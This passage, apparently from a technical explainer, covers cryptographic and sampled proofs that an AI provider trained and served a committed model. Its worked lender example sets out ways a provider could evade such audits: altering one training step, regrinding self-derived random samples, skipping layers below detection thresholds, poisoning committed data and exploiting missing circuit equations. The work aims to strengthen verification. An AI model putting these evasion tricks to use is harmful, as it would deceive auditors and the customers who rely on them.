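If a provider substitutes 1% of its answers and an auditor checks 300, the chance of missing every substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 300 checks work as well for a billion answers as for a hundred thousand. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases its auditing system on this fact, because needing only a fixed number of checks makes proofs practical even for a very busy service.

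If only one step is altered in a training run of a million steps, f is one in a million, and the same 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of detecting it. To reach 95%, the auditor would need proofs of 950,000 different steps. Dividing the run into segments of 1,000 steps and checking 300 of them raises the chance to 30%, but only because those segments contain 30% of the run.

### One bad answer and one bad step

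One bad answer in a million is as hard to find as one bad training step in a million, but it does less damage. If the lender uses a different model for one application, that customer gets a wrong score, but the other answers aren't affected.

A bad training step can affect every later answer. Suppose the lender trains the one-weight model for a million steps, which brings the weight very close to 2. In the last step, the only incorrect one, it subtracts an extra 1.5 and commits to the resulting weight of 0.5. Every customer who sends 3 now receives 1.5 instead of 6. The proofs of inference all pass because 0.5 is the committed weight.

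The auditor could insist on a proof of the last step, but then the lender would alter the step before it and make the change slightly larger to compensate. In this example, a change made early in the run would fade, because later steps move the weight back towards 2. But the loss of a large network has many low points, so later training may never undo the change.

A sampled proof of training therefore weakens the argument that joins training to inference. That argument's error bound includes a term, ε_train, which is negligible for a full proof but rises to 99.97% when only 300 of a million steps are sampled and one step has been altered.

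### Why the sample must come after the commitment

A provider that knows which training steps or answers the auditor will check can compute those honestly and cheat on the rest. The auditor must therefore choose the sample after the provider has committed to all the work.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the training of scientific models, does this with a public ledger. The scientist who trains the model divides the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each one, the examples it used and the weights at its end. After each pass over the data, the scientist publishes a Merkle root of these records. The hash of the ledger's next block, which nobody knew when the scientist published the root, determines which segments to check. The scientist can delete the records of the others. A second scientist repeats the chosen segments and compares the final weights, allowing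 for small differences. The method uses no zero-knowledge proof, and the second scientist needs the data and the weights, so it wouldn't suit the lender.

Many proof systems get their random numbers by hashing the provider's own commitments. This is safe if a dishonest provider would need something like 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to get a favourable number, but a small sample is much easier to evade. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a system that cuts an inference into blocks, commits to the values at every boundary and proves only some of the blocks. The system always proves the first and last blocks, which contain the user's input and the answer.

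In the largest test, with Llama-2-70B, the system proved three random blocks out of 161. A single false block had a 1.9% chance of being among them, so an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault to find it with 95% probability. If the provider can compute the sample itself, it can avoid even that small chance of detection by falsifying a value, committing to it, checking the sample and trying again if the sample includes a false block. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With two false blocks among 25 candidates and a sample of ten, the provider would need about three attempts on average.

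Lim and Yong therefore want an outside party to record exactly one commitment per request before anyone draws the random number. If the provider could register many commitments and pick one afterwards, or choose among several random numbers, it would regain its advantage. The provider could also refuse to produce a proof after seeing an unfavourable sample, so the auditor has to treat a refusal as a failed audit and never draw a replacement sample.

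Lim and Yong's system does not hide the weights. For TinyLlama, a small language model, proving seven of 47 blocks took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. The system can also put twelve requests into one proof, which reduces the time per request by a factor of 6.5. But the twelve requests share a single random sample, so counting them as twelve separate audits would overstate the chance of detection.

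### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, apply sampling to pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text. Their protocol has five stages:

1. Before training, the provider publishes a hash that covers its dataset, its starting weights and a description of the architecture and procedure. All three remain secret. The auditor commits to a random seed.
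2. The auditor picks examples from the dataset by number, and the provider proves one complete training step on them. This ties the published hash to a computation that the provider can perform.
3. During the run, the provider's GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the provider publishes these hashes in a chain. An independent device on the network cables hashes the traffic between the machines.
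4. The auditor signs the last hash in the chain, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and values the provider has to prove.
5. The provider loads the weights for each chosen step, repeats the step and proves that the chosen values match the published hashes and follow from the stated operations. For values that travelled between machines, the proof also checks them against the recorded traffic.

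Without the network device, a provider could publish a consistent chain of hashes for a run that never took place. The auditor can own the device. A cheaper option is a network card that signs its own records, but then the auditor has to trust the card's manufacturer.

Unlike most proofs of training, this one would check the floating-point operations that the GPUs performed. The provider must be able to repeat each step bit for bit, so its GPUs must add numbers in a fixed order. Checking every floating-point operation would take too much computation, so the auditor also samples within each step. For each matrix product, the provider proves that 4,605 randomly chosen entries are correct. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that the sample includes none of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰, but a change to a single entry would probably go undetected.

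Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million. The provider's overhead would be 2% to 10%, mostly from doing additions in a fixed order. The proofs would add about $326,000, which covers 10,000 checks of single operations, 500 checks of single layers, 100 checks of six layers in a row, and checks of ten complete training steps out of 100,000. The researchers expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips.

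They contrast this with an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs of training have an overhead of roughly 500,000 times, which they cite from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's compliance. The two numbers are for different guarantees, and almost all of the saving comes from leaving most of the computation unchecked. By the proposal's own figures, a proof of one complete step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. Checking every entry of every matrix product would multiply this by roughly another 100,000.

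The protocol can detect extensive cheating. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the auditor checks 1,000 steps, the chance of missing every wrong one is about 0.004%. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of catching a single targeted step is only about the number of steps checked divided by the total number of steps. For 1,000 checks in a run of 100,000 steps, that chance is 1%.

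Some claims need far fewer checks. A provider that secretly trains on twice as much data as it declared must use undeclared examples in about half of its steps, so checking seven random steps exposes it with 99% probability. Extra steps show up as extra traffic on the network device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a limit on computing power costs $15,000 to $25,000. The protocol is therefore better suited to enforcing the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations than to ruling out a back door. However, the device can't record an undeclared run on other machines.

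Nearly all of these figures are estimates. The team measured only the slowdown from doing additions in a fixed order, which was 1.6% to 8.2% when training a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. The team considers this the riskiest part of the plan and says a fundamental obstacle would force a redesign. Hardware faults would also cause an estimated 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and a dishonest provider could pass off its own changes as such errors.

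The design also excludes mixture-of-experts models, training spread over several data centres, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding some of its own outputs. These are large gaps for current systems because several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, and if a provider applies reinforcement learning after pre-training, the chain of proofs stops before the served model.

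### Random checks inside each answer

FlashProve-Next, Song's design for floating-point servers, divides the work behind each answer into three groups: processing the prompt, computing the reply and choosing its tokens. The proof samples 105 items from each group, 315 in total. In the first two groups, blocks that take more computation are more likely to be sampled.

The number 105 follows from the detection formula. By default, Song aims to catch a provider if at least half of any group is bad. One sample then misses the bad items with a probability of at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss them with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The provider derives the sample by hashing its own commitment, so it can keep changing the commitment until the sample misses the bad items. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the provider's chance of success to at most 2⁻⁴¹, just below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰.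 If an outside party supplies the random seed after the commitment, Song allows for 2³⁰ attempts and aims for 2⁻²⁰, so 51 samples per group are enough.

The proof guarantees nothing below the threshold, so a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass every time. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song considers one half sufficient because the common ways of saving money affect most of an answer. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for instance, makes every block wrong.

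How bad blocks are counted also matters. In one test, Song skipped half of a model's layers and recorded zeros as their inputs. Zero times any weight is zero, so most of these blocks passed as correct. Skipping the layers saved 38% of the computation, but only about 0.01% counted as bad. Song now also counts a block as bad if any of the few operations leading up to it went wrong. This raises the count to 38%, which is still below the default threshold. A more elaborate version of the trick could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only around 4% counts as bad. Song leaves it out of the guarantee as too exotic, and nobody has measured how it would affect the quality of the answers.

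The threshold for tokens is a more serious problem for the lender's customers. If a reply has 500 tokens and the lender changes the one that states the loan decision, 0.2% of the tokens break the rule. Song explicitly excludes such small changes. The proof protects customers against a cheaper substitute model, but a lender that runs the right model can still alter the decision.

### Lighter checks

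*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a protocol that reduces the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds by checking a few paths through the network. The provider commits to every intermediate value of the inference. The client picks one number in the output at random, and the provider opens it together with the values and weights that produced it. The client recomputes the number, then picks one of the values it came from and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

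Checking unconnected values would be less effective because, in the team's experiments, a substitute model's values usually became inconsistent with the committed weights only in the later layers. A random check in an early layer would probably pass. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the input, which the client knows.

The check is meant to detect when a provider has run a substitute model that behaves substantially differently. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, such substitutes never passed, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. But Anchuri and colleagues note that a provider can make subtler changes to a language model's output, which a random path is very unlikely to hit. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem. Anyone with the commitment to the weights can verify the answer, but the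 opened paths reveal some of the weights.

LambdaClass's *CommitLLM* is for models whose weights are public. The provider runs the model on GPUs as usual and returns a short receipt that commits the provider to the computation, the settings and the reply. If a client later challenges some of the tokens, the provider reveals the data behind them, and the client checks that data on a CPU.

For the matrix products, the client uses a method called Freivalds' check. In the earlier example, the input (1, 2) and the weight matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gave the output (19, 22). Before the service starts, the client picks a secret vector, here (3, 1), and multiplies the matrix by it once, which gives (21, 29). Later it checks that

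19·3 + 22·1 = 1·21 + 2·29

Both sides equal 79. If the provider changed 22 to 23, the left side would be 80 and the check would fail. A provider that knew the secret vector could return the wrong answer (18, 25), which also gives 79, so each client must keep its vector secret. Other people can't rely on one client's check unless they trust that client, but anyone can prepare their own check from the public weights.

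CommitLLM checks attention only approximately, to allow for floating-point rounding. A routine audit also samples the stored values for earlier tokens, while a deep audit opens all of them for the layers under challenge. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, which developed the protocol with LambdaClass, reports that recording the computation adds 12% to 14% to generation time, and that a routine check takes 1.3 milliseconds per token for Llama 70B. The 12% to 14% doesn't include producing the final commitment, which takes longer. The lender couldn't use this protocol without publishing its model.

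IMMACULATE works with secret weights and checks a sample of whole answers. The provider returns every answer with a commitment to the scores it used to choose the tokens. An auditor sends questions as an ordinary customer and reveals its identity only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove how far the committed scores are from those of the full-precision model.

A single check often misses a violation. In tests, it flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the answers from an 8-bit version, and between 42% and 99% of those from a smaller model. But the detection formula still applies. If a provider cheats on 10% of its answers and a check flags 1% of the bad ones, f is 0.001, and about 3,000 audits catch the provider with 95% probability. The system reduces the provider's throughput by at most 1%. Its prototype replaces the zero-knowledge proof with a program in attested hardware.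 This program takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. The auditor has to be honest, and the provider must not be able to recognise the auditor.

| Design | What a passed check supports | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | No large share of the training steps deviated from the procedure | An auditor with the network device's record, without the weights |
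| Lim and Yong | The sampled blocks of an answer are correct | Anyone with the model's public verification data |
| FlashProve-Next | Less than half of the computation and of the tokens in this answer is bad | Anyone with the model's identifier, the request, the answer and the proof |
| Anchuri and colleagues | The answer didn't come from a substantially different model | Anyone with the commitment to the weights |
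| CommitLLM | The opened parts of the answer match the public weights, approximately for attention | Anyone who prepares a secret key from the public weights |
| IMMACULATE | The provider isn't cheating on a large share of its answers | A trusted auditor |

### What an unchecked answer is worth

Suppose an auditor checks 300 of the lender's answers and finds nothing wrong. If the lender had substituted at least 1% of its answers, the auditor would probably have caught it. A customer whose score wasn't checked therefore has good evidence about the service as a whole but no proof of their own score. If the lender treats one applicant in a thousand differently, an auditor who checks 300 answers will miss this about 74% of the time.

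A penalty can deter a provider that only wants to save money. If a substitution saves one cent and the auditor checks one answer in 10,000, a penalty above $100 makes cheating unprofitable. The same penalty may not deter a lender that wants to turn down one particular applicant, because the lender may gain much more than a cent.

A customer has more reason to trust an unchecked answer if they can still demand a proof of it. This requires the lender to commit to every answer when it sends it, keep the data needed for a proof, and face a penalty if it doesn't respond. A customer who was refused a loan knows which answer to challenge, whereas nobody has a comparable reason to pick out an altered training step from a million others.

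## What two joined proofs still do not show

Suppose the lender proves every training step, proves the answer 2.76 to a customer who sent 3, and uses the same commitment in both proofs. By the composition argument, the answer is f(T(D, r), 3), where D is the data committed to in C_D. The customer still doesn't know whether D contains real credit histories, how well the model treats other applicants, whether the lender has a second model, or whether the software that accepted the proofs works correctly.

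### Whether the data were genuine

A commitment binds a prover to its data but doesn't show that the data are genuine. If the lender in the worked example changes (2, 4) to (2, 1.9) before it commits, training ends at exactly 0.5, the weight it wanted to serve, instead of 0.92. Its proof of training and its proof of inference for the answer 1.5 are both valid.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues exclude data poisoning from ZkAudit's guarantees. In its usual form, an outsider slips bad records into an honest developer's dataset. Luck and colleagues stress that in an audit the provider itself may be the attacker. It can then replace every record and ignore any defence it was supposed to run.

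The missing premise is that somebody the customer trusts has confirmed the records. A digital signature can supply it. Suppose a credit bureau signs the dataset with its secret key. The lender then proves one more equation along with the training relation:

Verify(pk, D, σ) = yes

The bureau's public key pk is part of the statement, and the signature σ is part of the witness along with the data, so the records stay hidden. The lender would have to forge the bureau's signature to train on 1.9 instead of 4.

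If the bureau signs each record separately, the lender can leave some out. Without the record (1, 2), for instance, training ends at 0.8. Signing a hash of the whole dataset prevents this, but the bureau then has to decide which records belong in the dataset.

Separate signatures also allow the lender to use a record several times, which weakens differential privacy. The private training procedure adds enough noise to hide one record. If a customer's record appears ten times, a procedure with an ε of 0.5 (and a δ of 0) guarantees that customer only an ε of 5, even though the proof of private training is still valid. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person sign their record with their own key, and that the provider prove that every record has a different signer. They leave an efficient version to future work. Somebody would also have to check that the keys belong to real people, or the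 lender could invent customers along with their records.

### A bank's records and a suspected theft

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, looks at data origin from the side of the data's owner. A bank suspects that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records. Handing those records to an auditor as evidence might itself violate data protection law. The design lets the auditor compare the two datasets without seeing either:

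1. The bank computes a 48-byte key from each of its records and publishes a commitment to the set of keys.
2. Before training, the company publishes commitments to its own training data, including a key for each record.
3. The company trains a linear or logistic regression model and proves each step.
4. For each of the company's keys, the bank proves either that the key is in its set or that it isn't.

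The bank commits to a tree with a place for every possible key, so it can prove that a key is absent by showing that the key's place is empty. Micali, Rabin and Kilian invented this method, known as zero-knowledge sets. In Sharma's tests on credit card data, the auditor found every record that came from the bank and flagged no others. Each check takes about 4.5 milliseconds. A training step on 256 records of 23 features each took about three seconds to prove and half a second to verify. Sharma estimates that 100 steps on 30,000 records would take about ten hours to prove.

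In this case a match is evidence of misuse. The same check could also support a claim that the data were authorised, if the auditor required every key to be in the bank's set.

The company can cheat more easily when the auditor checks that records are absent than when the auditor checks that they are present. The keys depend on the exact values in a record, so a company that rounds every stolen income to the nearest ten euros gets new keys, and the auditor finds no matches. The same rounding would make the company fail a check that requires matches. The keys also contain no random number, because the bank and the company must get the same key from the same record. Anyone can therefore test guesses about a record, which Sharma considers a real risk when the features have few possible values.

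The proof of training and the keys may also be based on different data. The company commits to its table of data twice, by column for the proof of training and by row for the keys. Sharma assumes that both commitments contain the same table but doesn't prove it, so a dishonest company could train on the stolen records and compute the keys from harmless ones. Sharma proposes checking that the tables match by opening both commitments at a shared random position, and ranks this first among tasks for future work.

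### What ZKPROV proves

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to tie a language model's answer to an approved dataset without proving the training. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a hash of the dataset together with a description of its contents. The provider fine-tunes a base model W₀ on these data to get a model W. For each answer, it then proves four things:

1. The authority's signature on the hash and description is valid.
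2. In every layer, the committed difference ΔW equals W − W₀.
3. In every layer, a committed number B is the inner product of ΔW and a vector v, which means that someone multiplied their matching entries and added up the results. The provider computes v by hashing random numbers from its own commitments.
4. A public hash covers the question, the answer and the commitment to the signed description.

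This list includes neither the training procedure nor the forward pass. Suppose the lender holds a signed dataset, starts from a base weight of 0 and types in a weight of 0.5 without training. ΔW is 0.5, and if v is 7, B is 3.5. A customer sends 3, and the lender returns 100. All four statements are true, so the proof passes.

The proof therefore shows that the provider holds a description signed by the authority, that it has committed to some weights, and that it named this dataset when it gave this answer. It doesn't show that the data influenced the weights or that the weights produced the answer. The only link between the dataset and the weights is v, which the provider derives from random numbers and not from the records. Namazi and colleagues nevertheless claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data, but under their soundness theorem, a proof counts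 as forged only if it contains a signature on a description the authority never signed.

These omissions help explain why ZKPROV is fast. On a laptop, proofs for 8 to 32 layers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds, although the paper's comparison with other systems gives 122 seconds. Namazi and colleagues propose combining ZKPROV with a proof of training such as Kaizen and with a proof of inference. ZKPROV would contribute the authority's signature, which the other two proofs lack. The proof of training would have to use the data whose hash the authority signed.

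A signature also moves the customer's trust to whoever signed. Namazi and colleagues assume the authority is honest. The hospital's signature on its records is valid even if the records contain mistakes.

### From raw records to training data

Developers rarely train on records exactly as they were signed. They remove duplicates, filter out bad entries and convert the rest into numbers of a suitable size. If the bureau signs an income of 52,000 and the training program receives 0.52, the signature won't match.

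Photographs have the same problem. Some cameras sign each picture, but Balan and colleagues point out that the signature no longer matches the picture once someone crops or resizes it. Editing software can sign the new version, but people then have to trust the software, and an attacker who controlled it could sign any image.

The repair is another proof in the chain. If P is a public rule for preparing data, the provider proves that

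D = P(D_raw)

and that the authority signed D_raw. This has the same form as the proof that one weight is the rounded version of another. Dividing every income by 100,000 is easy to prove. Filtering web pages with a second neural network is much harder, because the provider would need a proof of inference for every page. Balan and colleagues find that current pipelines don't make this stage fully verifiable. The auditor would also have to read the rule, because "leave out everyone who repaid a loan late" is a preparation rule too.

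### Whether the model behaves well on new cases

A model trained on genuine data with a proven procedure may still be bad, so an auditor will want to test it. Luck and colleagues show that a model honestly trained on committed data can be over 99% accurate in an audit and less than 30% accurate on fresh cases from the same population. A proof of training would not expose such a model, because the provider did train it honestly. The standard statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data did not expose it either.

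The customer has no reason to think that the result on the audit data carries over to other applicants. Ordinary soundness guarantees only that the committed model achieved the stated result on the cases in the statement, which are the audit data.

Luck and colleagues therefore define security in terms of the whole population. Their definition has to leave some room for error, because an auditor sees only a finite sample. Suppose the model may get at most a fraction t of all cases wrong, and the auditor allows a margin δ. The auditor tests n cases and accepts the model if it gets at most a fraction t + δ of them wrong. The definition then requires the following, except with a small probability:

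| True error rate in the population | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| At most t | The model passes |
| Between t and t + 2δ | The model may pass or fail |
| More than t + 2δ | The model fails |

The probability of a wrong result is at most 2e^(−2nδ²), where n is the number of test cases and δ is the margin. If the lender promises an error rate of at most 5% and the auditor tests 10,000 cases with a margin of 2 percentage points, the model passes with up to 7% of the sample wrong. Customers can then rely on a true error rate of at most 9%, with less than a 0.1% chance that the audit result is wrong. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and the work of proving the results grows with the number of cases.

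This formula treats the test cases as random draws, independent of the model. The test data must therefore be kept independent of both the model and its training data, which the auditor can do by drawing the cases only after the provider has committed. Keeping most of the cases secret isn't enough. In Luck and colleagues' experiments, attacks on accuracy and fairness audits worked even when the provider knew only a small fraction of the test data beforehand.

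Test data also become less useful after an audit, because the audit usually reveals the cases to the provider, which could use them to prepare its next model. To avoid this, the auditor has to collect new cases for every update, keep the cases hidden with multi-party computation, or check the model continuously on customers' own queries.

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published methods of certifying models and found no fault in the cryptography of any of them. Three of the methods resist this kind of attack. One certifies accuracy, and the other two certify fairness and require checks for as long as the model is in use. Another three are vulnerable, two that certify fairness and one that certifies differentially private training. The remaining three certify accuracy, and their security depends on the test data. Their papers don't make clear when the provider sees these data, but they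 suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance. Even the three resistant methods prove results only for the cases they examine, and their papers don't extend the guarantee to the population.

A guarantee for the population is still an average. If 2% of applicants live in one district and the model gets all of them wrong, this adds only two points to the error rate, and the model could easily pass. The guarantee also applies only to the population the auditor sampled, and the people who apply for loans after a recession may be quite different.

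### Whether the lender has other models

A proof of training shows that certain data and random numbers produce the committed model. The proof remains valid whatever other models the lender trains. In Sharma's design, a dishonest company could train one model on the stolen records and a second on clean data, then declare only the second. The auditor would correctly find no match.

The customer's proof of inference rules out a substitute model only for the score it proves. The lender could compute and prove this score, then use another model to decide whether to grant the loan. To prevent this, the proven function f has to include the decision as well as the score, and the lender has to be bound by the result.

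Showing that something is absent requires a complete list of the places where it could be. The bank can prove that a key is missing from its set because the commitment fixes the whole set. No commitment covers everything a company computes, so an auditor has to find something else to count.

For models in use, the auditor could compare the number of decisions with the number of proofs. If the lender's accounts show 10,000 loan decisions in a month but only 9,400 have a proof, a different model may have made the remaining 600. This works if the accounts are complete, which financial auditors already have reasons to check.

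For large training runs, the auditor could count computing power. Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs that can each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations per year in total. If the company's declared training, inference and proving account for 70% of this, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations remain unexplained. That is too few for a secret training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but three years of unexplained operations at the same rate would be enough.

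Such a calculation needs a full inventory of the company's chips, a reliable record of their use and some assurance that the company hasn't rented others. Network recording can't provide that assurance. The method doesn't work for small models. Training the logistic regression model in Garg and colleagues' experiment took about one second, so no inventory of chips could show that a lender hasn't trained a second credit model. For such models, a regulator has to rely on inspections, employees who report violations and penalties.

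### Whether the code is correct

Knowledge soundness is a property of a protocol, and it doesn't rule out human mistakes in the customer's software or in the circuit that software checks. If the circuit's designers leave out an equation, a provider can prove false statements without breaking any cryptography.

Sharma found and fixed such an omission in the thesis's own verifier for linear regression. The verifier didn't check that the errors used in a training step were the differences between the predictions and the correct outputs, which is the equation e = p − y in the worked example. The second step starts from a weight of 0.2 and should have an error of −3.6. Without that equation, the lender can enter −1.5 instead. The gradient is then −3, the new weight is 0.5, and every remaining equation holds.

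Ordinary tests don't reveal a missing equation, because the verifier still accepts honest proofs without it. Developers also have to test false witnesses, for example by changing one value at a time and checking that the verifier rejects the result, but this finds only the kinds of cheating they thought to try.

Errors can also arise outside the circuit. Sharma's prototype generates the public parameters of its commitments from fixed strings of text, so anyone who knows the strings can break the commitments' binding property. This is harmless in a speed test, but Sharma notes that a real service would need jointly generated parameters.

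A security proof on paper may also describe a slightly different system from the one that runs. Namazi and colleagues give one formula for the vector v in their algorithm and another in their security proof. The proof also assumes a system called HyperNova, while their tests used its predecessor, Nova. They acknowledge that the complexity of implementing their framework is a risk and suggest formal verification tools to address it.

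A machine-checked proof has to be exact about such details. The people writing it define the training step as an ordinary mathematical function and the circuit as a list of equations, both in a language such as Lean. They then have to prove that any values that satisfy all the equations also give the function's result. If the equation e = p − y were missing, they couldn't complete the proof, because the error of −1.5 is a counterexample. They also couldn't complete it if the circuit lacked a necessary range proof.

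A bug in the provider's proof-generating program won't deceive the customer, because a correct verifier will reject faulty proofs. Such bugs are a greater risk to the provider, since an error in how the program draws random numbers could reveal the secret weights. The customer depends on the circuit, the public parameters and the verifier being correct. The verifier is a sensible place to start formal verification because it is usually much smaller than the program that produces the proofs. The Lean proofs for FlashProve cover the protocol but not the software that implements it.

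Somebody also has to read the specification to check that it describes the approved procedure. Suppose a regulator approved a learning rate of 0.1, but the formal description of the training step contains 0.01. Lean would accept a proof that the circuit matches this description, and the lender could then produce a valid proof that it had trained the model with the wrong learning rate.
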